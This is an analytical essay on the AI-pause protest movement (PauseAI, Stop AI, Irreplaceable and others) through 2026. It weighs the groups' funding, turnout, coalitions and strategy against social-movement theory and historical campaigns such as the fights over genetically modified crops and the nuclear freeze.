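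The license lets PauseAI cut off a group that turns violent or drifts into a different cause. It could also slow growth in a whirlwind, when people start groups without asking anyone. This is in tension with PauseAI's promise, in its public guide to growing the movement, to "give up some of our control to let others grow." A small executive team has replaced a leadership group of around twenty, and senior volunteers and chapter leads now give their views through an advisory council. PauseAI has at least published these arrangements, whereas Sunrise's trainers kept quiet about who controlled the money. But Sunrise's members also wanted a share in decisions, and an advisory role may not satisfy PauseAI's members either.

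The Englers emphasize recruiting strangers whom a trigger event brings in from outside existing groups, while PauseAI relies more on friends, colleagues and relatives. In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps a new local leader plan a first event, travels to the city for it, and then brings the new group into a monthly call. Da Rui and Fournes want organizers to train the next organizers, so that growth does not depend on hiring. Otpor multiplied its trainers in much the same way, but Da Rui and Fournes cite the civil rights organizer Ella Baker as their example. A conference in Brussels trained around 80 people from 15 countries, and within weeks some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium. Even so, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, which was already more than the federation as a whole could take in.

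Like the Englers, PauseAI values a demand for the support it attracts. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal." They chose it partly because a movement needs one clear demand to gather around, and they expect the resulting constituency to help pass other safety policies. PauseAI also wants the demand met in full, with a treaty that includes verification and enforcement.

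### Three years on $600,000

Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total spending since 2023 at under $600,000, or about $200,000 a year. By June 2026 it had national groups in more than 15 countries. The French group had over a hundred paying members and its own paid staff. The German group had briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and British volunteers had gathered 60 policymakers' signatures on an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. These figures come from people raising money, and even if accurate, they are better evidence of skill at lobbying and publicity than of an ability to bring out crowds.

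PauseAI's largest protest up to then took place in London on 28 February 2026, when about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, only half of them came with PauseAI. The rest came with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's current harms. The march reached some outsiders. Marchers interviewed for Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* had not been following Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had dominated AI news that week. Even some who shared PauseAI's fears had reservations. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, philh (2026) thinks AI companies are worryingly close to building superintelligence, but had mixed feelings about the march, which was philh's first protest.

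### Does a movement have to be ready?

Da Rui and Fournes write that a whirlwind makes the impossible achievable "only for a movement already built and waiting to seize it." This goes further than the Englers, who count Occupy as a whirlwind although it spread with almost no central planning. Alinsky's group in Chicago already existed when the Freedom Riders came, but it was built for neighborhood campaigns and dropped its plans to use the moment. The Englers argue instead that preparation helps a movement keep the people a surge brings in. Extinction Rebellion's first months support this, since its organizers had the next big date ready for every recruit. Da Rui and Fournes's stronger claim is also convenient in an appeal for funds, because it implies that donors must give before the whirlwind comes.

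A test came within months, on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, publicly accused the companies of "gambling with our lives." *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British group in the following days. The group's director, Joseph Miller, recalled that only he and one other person had attended its first protest in 2023. In the post *Crunch Time is Now*, Fournes urged people who work on AI safety to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians, because the opening would last days, not weeks. He told them to volunteer with existing organizations, which were "capacity constrained."

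This was very close to the event that PauseAI had been waiting for, and PauseAI did not cause it. The group met its first big surge without enough money to be sure of keeping its paid team through the winter. In June, da Rui and Fournes had expected funds to run out in October. Fournes later reported a donation that should add two months, to about December, and he had a fallback plan to return to a volunteer-run structure. Bare survival would cost $300,000 a year, according to the June post, and the full growth plan would cost about $1 million.

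Larger protests followed. On 21 November about 1,000 people, more than three times as many as in February, marched from near the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street to demand a pause, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the same figure and credits PauseAI with the turnout. But if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 5 percent of the people who signed up in September marched. Many recruits may live far from London or prefer to write to their representatives, so the percentage is only a rough measure of absorption. Extinction Rebellion's gathering at Parliament in 2023 was about 60 times as large as the November march.

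In the United States, a much newer group, Irreplaceable, also tried to use the opening. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched it in August 2026. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that on 20 October the group held a walkout in 50 cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. It could do this after two months partly because it could call on older groups. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement among the partners. This suggests that existing organization does help groups use an opening, but that it need not have been built for AI. Still, KQED's reporter found only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

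### Stop AI and Stop the AI Race

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco area, uses civil disobedience, which PauseAI avoids. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest, much as Extinction Rebellion's members did on London's bridges. This is escalation by the Momentum guide's measures, since the protesters cause disruption and bear the consequences themselves. Stop AI did not necessarily learn this from the Englers, because activists were blocking doors and going to jail long before their book.

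In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat involving a person who had been associated with Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned any form of violence, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. PauseAI had to respond even though the incident didn't involve its own members. Its rules require it to publicly disassociate itself from anyone who advocates violence, and da Rui and Fournes think that a slow response could be catastrophic. PauseAI's revocable license doesn't help in this case, because Stop AI never used PauseAI's name.

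Stop the AI Race asks the heads of AI companies to commit to pausing if their rivals do. A chief executive can make that promise without losing ground, since the company wouldn't have to pause until the others had promised too. This answers the usual excuse that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to a competitor. The demand is also directed at the people who can grant it, as McAlevey's power analysis requires. But the promise would be hard to enforce because companies could disagree about whether a rival had really stopped, which is one reason PauseAI wants a treaty with inspections.

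The group's crowds have also been small. About two dozen people came to its rally outside a technology conference on 17 September, nine days after Coxon's accusation, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The group later joined Irreplaceable's walkout as a partner.

### Few other citations

Explicit references to the Englers are rare in AI activism, and the post by da Rui and Fournes appears to be the only clear one from a pause group. PauseAI does not mention them in its *Theory of Change* or its guide to growth. Other campaigners share the Englers' interest in learning from past movements but use different examples. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, proposes that experienced organizers mentor people who are worried about AI. Its model is a coalition in Pittsburgh whose members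 include two unions of about 1,000 people each. The coalition starts from institutions that people already belong to, which is Alinsky's method, though its founder may not have had him in mind.

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is a more popular model. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) admires how easily ordinary people could understand the proposal. Local activists first put the idea on the ballot in three Massachusetts districts, where 59 percent voted for it, and later ballots covered about a third of the American electorate. In June 1982 an estimated one million people marched for it in New York. Irreplaceable uses that march to advertise its walkout. The timetable in its *Our Plan* runs through the 2028 elections to binding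 federal rules by the start of 2030, so it depends more on the electoral calendar than on trigger events.

People may also have carried the Englers' methods into AI protest without citing them. Sunrise backed the October walkout, and Extinction Rebellion organized a march in London with Pull the Plug on 5 December 2026, which drew hundreds. But their involvement is weak evidence of influence, since both groups had dropped their original plans years earlier. The December march was also not a pause protest. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* called for democratic oversight and regulation of AI. Da Rui and Fournes had reported that people who joined the February march over present-day harms came to support a pause by the end of the day, but their former partners did not march for one nine months later.

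## Does AI suit this kind of movement?

AI partly suits the model. It supplies many events that could set off a surge, and more than half of Americans now see it as harmful. But the danger that pause groups care most about is hard to picture, AI companies don't depend much on the people a march can reach, and a treaty would need China's consent.

### Trigger events

In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in several AI protests compared them with the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. The work involved 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. The researcher spent only about ten more hours on protest movements in general and is less sure of the lessons for AI. The campaign is an encouraging precedent because it beat a rich industry. Europe in effect stopped approving new GM crops from 1999 to 2002.

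Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. The researcher credits activists together with three trigger events: the mad cow disease scare and the arrival of the first modified crops in March 1996, and the news in February 1997 that Dolly the sheep had been cloned. Mad cow disease and Dolly had no logical connection with modified food, but press coverage of the crops grew and became more hostile. The hostility probably mattered more than the amount of coverage. If AI is similar, its trigger need not be a disaster that AI causes. The researcher suggests that a strike by AI safety researchers or mass layoffs might be enough.

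The campaigners managed this without huge crowds, as far as the researcher could find, with no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people. But they had allies in power. Green parties sat in several governments, and national governments could ban a crop on their own. AI protesters had no such allies in 2023, and the researcher thought this outweighed every reason for optimism.

The movement now has federal legislation to support. Irreplaceable links to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. But the industry has also become a stronger opponent. The researcher was reassured that AI companies were probably spending less on lobbying than biotech companies once had. Biotech companies spent over $140 million in the United States from 1998 to 2003. By spring 2026, a single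 network of pro-AI campaign funds claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

*Where is the AI safety movement?*, written by the protest research group Social Change Lab and published by Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, listed five ingredients of a successful movement: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and political opportunities. AI scored badly on nearly all of them. People were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it," no trigger event had occurred, and when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about the end of humanity, news coverage moved on to other subjects. The first judgment is already out of date. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55 percent of American adults called AI a force for harm rather than good, as reported in The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I.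 Gathers Momentum* (2026).

### The test of autumn 2026

Several events that autumn could have served as triggers. Jacob Coxon made his accusation in September. In the US midterm elections that followed, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

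Mass participation did not follow. In San Francisco, hundreds of people had already marched to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July, according to Hunter's *Photos* (2026), but the rallies there in September and October drew about two dozen each. More than 100 demonstrators came to Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day it first sold shares to the public, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Turnout was higher in London, although Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported hundreds of people at PauseAI's November march, not 1,000.

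A few people were willing to sacrifice much more than an afternoon. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes the movement on 2 December, when 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. Pho saw a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

The autumn is a fair test of whether Coxon's accusation could bring people onto the streets, because they had three months to turn out. The accusation mostly led to sign-ups. The autumn is a poor test of the staff fears and the training delay, because both came less than two weeks before the December march in London. The delay may even have calmed people. Crowd sizes also don't measure active support at the ballot box. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local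 contests, but that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well. That is some evidence of active support, though it falls well short of a whirlwind.

### An abstract danger

Chris, a 33-year-old who marched with PauseAI in November, told Anadolu Agency he knew his fear of superintelligence sounded crazy and like science fiction. People who worry about job losses or a data center behind the school don't have to make that admission. KQED reported that signs at the October walkout outside OpenAI read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers."

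Supporters of a broad coalition would start from these complaints. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who organizes the left wing of Humans First, says that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction will not get hundreds of people to a protest. He argues that people already hurt by AI will fight hardest, and that a few unaccountable executives are the source of both their complaints and the fear of extinction. Humans First also recruits conservatives. The co-founder of Women for Trump directs its work with them, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Irreplaceable similarly wants one movement to protect people's freedoms, share AI's economic benefits and prevent superintelligence.

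Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks this would waste the cause's best assets, which are the credibility of its experts and a vague public preference for regulation. He expects a populist movement to drop extinction risk, because the demands that rally a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centers, often make poor policy. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate anyway and that whichever organized groups turn up will shape the result.

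One PauseAI organizer at first favored a broad movement but changed their mind after about a year. They had expected people who joined for other reasons to become concerned about extinction risk, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organizer persuaded those running a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share PauseAI's material, and got "literally zero uptake." Media campaigns about copyright did little better. The organizer now wants extinction risk to be central to everything PauseAI does. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken safety commitments it made at a summit in Seoul, the signs, the speeches and even the comic sketch mentioned extinction.

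This experience is evidence against one kind of broad message, in which a group advertises its own demand to people angry about something else. It is weaker evidence against a coalition that also fights for the artists' demands. The researcher who studied modified crops had also recommended artists as allies, but meant that PauseAI should publicly support their lawsuits and raise money for them.

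PauseAI's supporters already have different concerns about AI. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. These people don't necessarily change their minds. Someone who attended the February march disputes da Rui and Fournes's report that people there came to support a pause. The attendee says that people at each table at the closing assembly listed their concerns, and that extinction was included because some of them had believed in it beforehand.

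Protesters may be able to make extinction risk itself less abstract. The sociologist William Gamson argued that abstract claims about future harm do not stir people emotionally, even when they are convincing. The researcher on modified crops therefore advised AI protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, by asking why a few executives are allowed to gamble with everyone's lives. Coxon used almost the same words, and tens of thousands of people signed up. The timing fits the advice, but Coxon was also an insider, and that may have impressed people more than the wording did.

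### Whose cooperation do AI companies need?

Transformer names customers, workers, investors and voters as the people with the most leverage over large corporations, so they are the most likely pillars of support for AI companies.

Customers were decisive, or at least helpful, in the campaign against genetically modified crops. The supermarket chain Iceland dropped genetically modified ingredients in March 1998, and other large European chains had followed by spring 1999. The researcher doubted that customer pressure would work on AI companies, because they were not seeking quick profits (OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022), people used AI in too many ways to boycott it, and many of the best models were free. Anthropic's stock market debut weakens the point about profits, since its managers now have public shareholders to satisfy. But those shareholders may well want faster development, and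 a boycott is still no easier to organize.

Workers look more promising. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Employees spoke up again in September 2026, and Irreplaceable collected their statements with dates. On the day of Coxon's accusation, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent. Two days later an OpenAI researcher called for a slowdown, and Amodei called for one on 12 September. The order of events suggests that staff can influence a chief executive, though Amodei may have reached this view without them.

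Protesters have limited power to set off such a revolt. They also have sympathizers inside the companies whom they could lose, whereas the campaigners against modified crops had none inside Monsanto. The leader of PauseAI US publicly tells people that it is wrong to work for an AI company. One of her colleagues defends this, but another safety advocate says that her personal attacks make it hard to work with her group. McAlevey's method would start by finding the organic leaders among the staff, which nobody can do by protesting outside the building.

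Companies also need land, power and permits for data centers, and protesters have had real success opposing these projects. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that grassroots opposition to local data centers has been much easier to organize than a movement for AI safety. Local officials answer to nearby residents, but a developer turned away by one county can try the next, so these victories are more likely to slow AI development and raise its cost than to stop it.

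### A treaty needs China

The opponents of genetically modified crops won partly because Europe's rules let a few countries block approvals for the rest. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new crops, and the European Commission could not override them. A pause in five European countries would not affect most advanced AI development, which takes place mainly in the United States and China. The Chinese government restricts open protest, and PauseAI has not yet organized in Asia.

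A potential donor to PauseAI asked how much pressure outside the United States would help, and guessed, without evidence, that a treaty would be three times as likely to go through if American rather than Australian politicians proposed it. Volunteers replied that countries such as Indonesia and Singapore could propose terms that neither the United States nor China would have to treat as surrender. PauseAI's leaders add that Chinese officials have their own reasons for caution. In 2025 China added loss of control to the risks tracked in its AI safety framework, and leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophe.

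These replies make a treaty look less hopeless, but they rely on diplomacy and the Chinese government's own judgment, neither of which the Englers' model explains. Public pressure within China would probably be weak even if people could march. In an Edelman poll from November 2025, 87 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 percent in the United States. The nuclear freeze campaign faced a similar problem, because the Soviet Union suppressed independent peace groups. The United States and the Soviet Union still signed a major arms treaty in 1987, though historians disagree about how much credit the marchers deserve.

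A smaller goal would avoid some of this. The researcher who studied modified crops considered only a temporary pause by the United States, which might be able to pause alone because of its control over the supply of advanced chips.

### Too little time

Chris also told Anadolu Agency that experts were warning of superintelligence within perhaps a year or two. In June 2026 PauseAI's chief executive was over 80 percent confident that the group would build a large and effective movement in under two years if it got ten times its resources. So even by this hopeful estimate from someone raising money, the movement might not be ready until after superintelligence arrives.

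Some activists conclude that there is no time to organize and that people should mobilize at once. One argued in 2025 that AI investment might soon crash, and that donors should pay for more full-time staff at groups already resisting AI, including PauseAI and groups of voice actors, tech workers and Christians. These groups could then act together while AI companies were weak. The crash had not come by December 2026, but the advice doesn't depend on it, because groups that already had staff could make better use of any sudden opening.

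Irreplaceable drew people as well as partner groups from older movements. Jeremy Ornstein, who led its October rally outside OpenAI, was a key organizer in the Sunrise Movement from 2018 to 2022, according to NBC News. But a partner group can lend its name with little effort, so McAlevey would have asked what share of National Nurses United's members walked out.

Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, which is a reason to do both protest and patient work. If it takes ten years, groups that put everything into one season of protest will regret it. Some patient work also gets results early. A volunteer in Tasmania wrote one letter to a member of parliament and was offered a meeting.

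### Do small groups stay small?

PauseAI's critics also doubt that years of small protests lead to large ones. One critic took part in protests against an American copyright bill and against a new railway station in Stuttgart, and remembers that they were large almost from the start, grew for about a month and then shrank. They followed heavy media coverage rather than a series of small demonstrations. The critic is unsure, but thinks that a movement that hasn't grown much for many months probably won't, and that its small protests may even make the public a little harder to rouse later.

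Others replied that the Stuttgart protests drew on a long history of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. They added that the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 led to mass protests in Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, but to almost nothing in other countries. On this view, PauseAI does not need to grow steadily, as long as it is already in place when a shock occurs.

Germany's movement, however, was decades old and very large. It had a strong Green party alongside it, and the country had already passed one law to give up nuclear power. The example shows what a big movement can do with a shock, but it is weak evidence about a group that could bring out 300 people. PauseAI's protests in London are better evidence against the critic, because they grew, though slowly, from two people to several hundred or more in about three years.

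### Who would control the pressure?

A movement might also create public pressure and then lose control of it. Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to protect the public from the railroads, and by some accounts the railroads later used it to suppress competition. Critics of PauseAI imagine AI companies doing something similar. In this scenario, the companies form a body to regulate themselves, win it a seat on the panel that decides which research is allowed, and get the panel to forbid everyone else's research while their own continues under an exemption for safety research. The person who relayed this argument still favors campaigning for a halt, but thinks this outcome could be worse than having no movement.

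Some readers replied that even rules captured by the industry would slow the race, since fewer companies would be in it. They may be right, but the remaining companies would then be richer, better connected and harder to regulate.

PauseAI's leaders accept that the danger is real. They want a demand clear enough that supporters can tell when somebody has tampered with it, backed by careful drafting from policy organizations. They also rely on trained members who expect tricks from the industry, and on staying out of party politics so that no party can take over the movement. For example, a volunteer said that when PauseAI Australia suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a representative of another national group, who had worked on climate, warned within minutes that companies could exploit them and gave examples from greenwashing.

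That shows that experienced members can spot a bad deal, but not that they can block one. Politicians who want to be seen to act can bargain with the companies directly. After a surge, most supporters would be new, and many would have come for reasons other than extinction. Anthropic's training delay is a small example. It gives protesters a little of what they have been asking for, but Amodei chose its length and let smaller-scale research continue.
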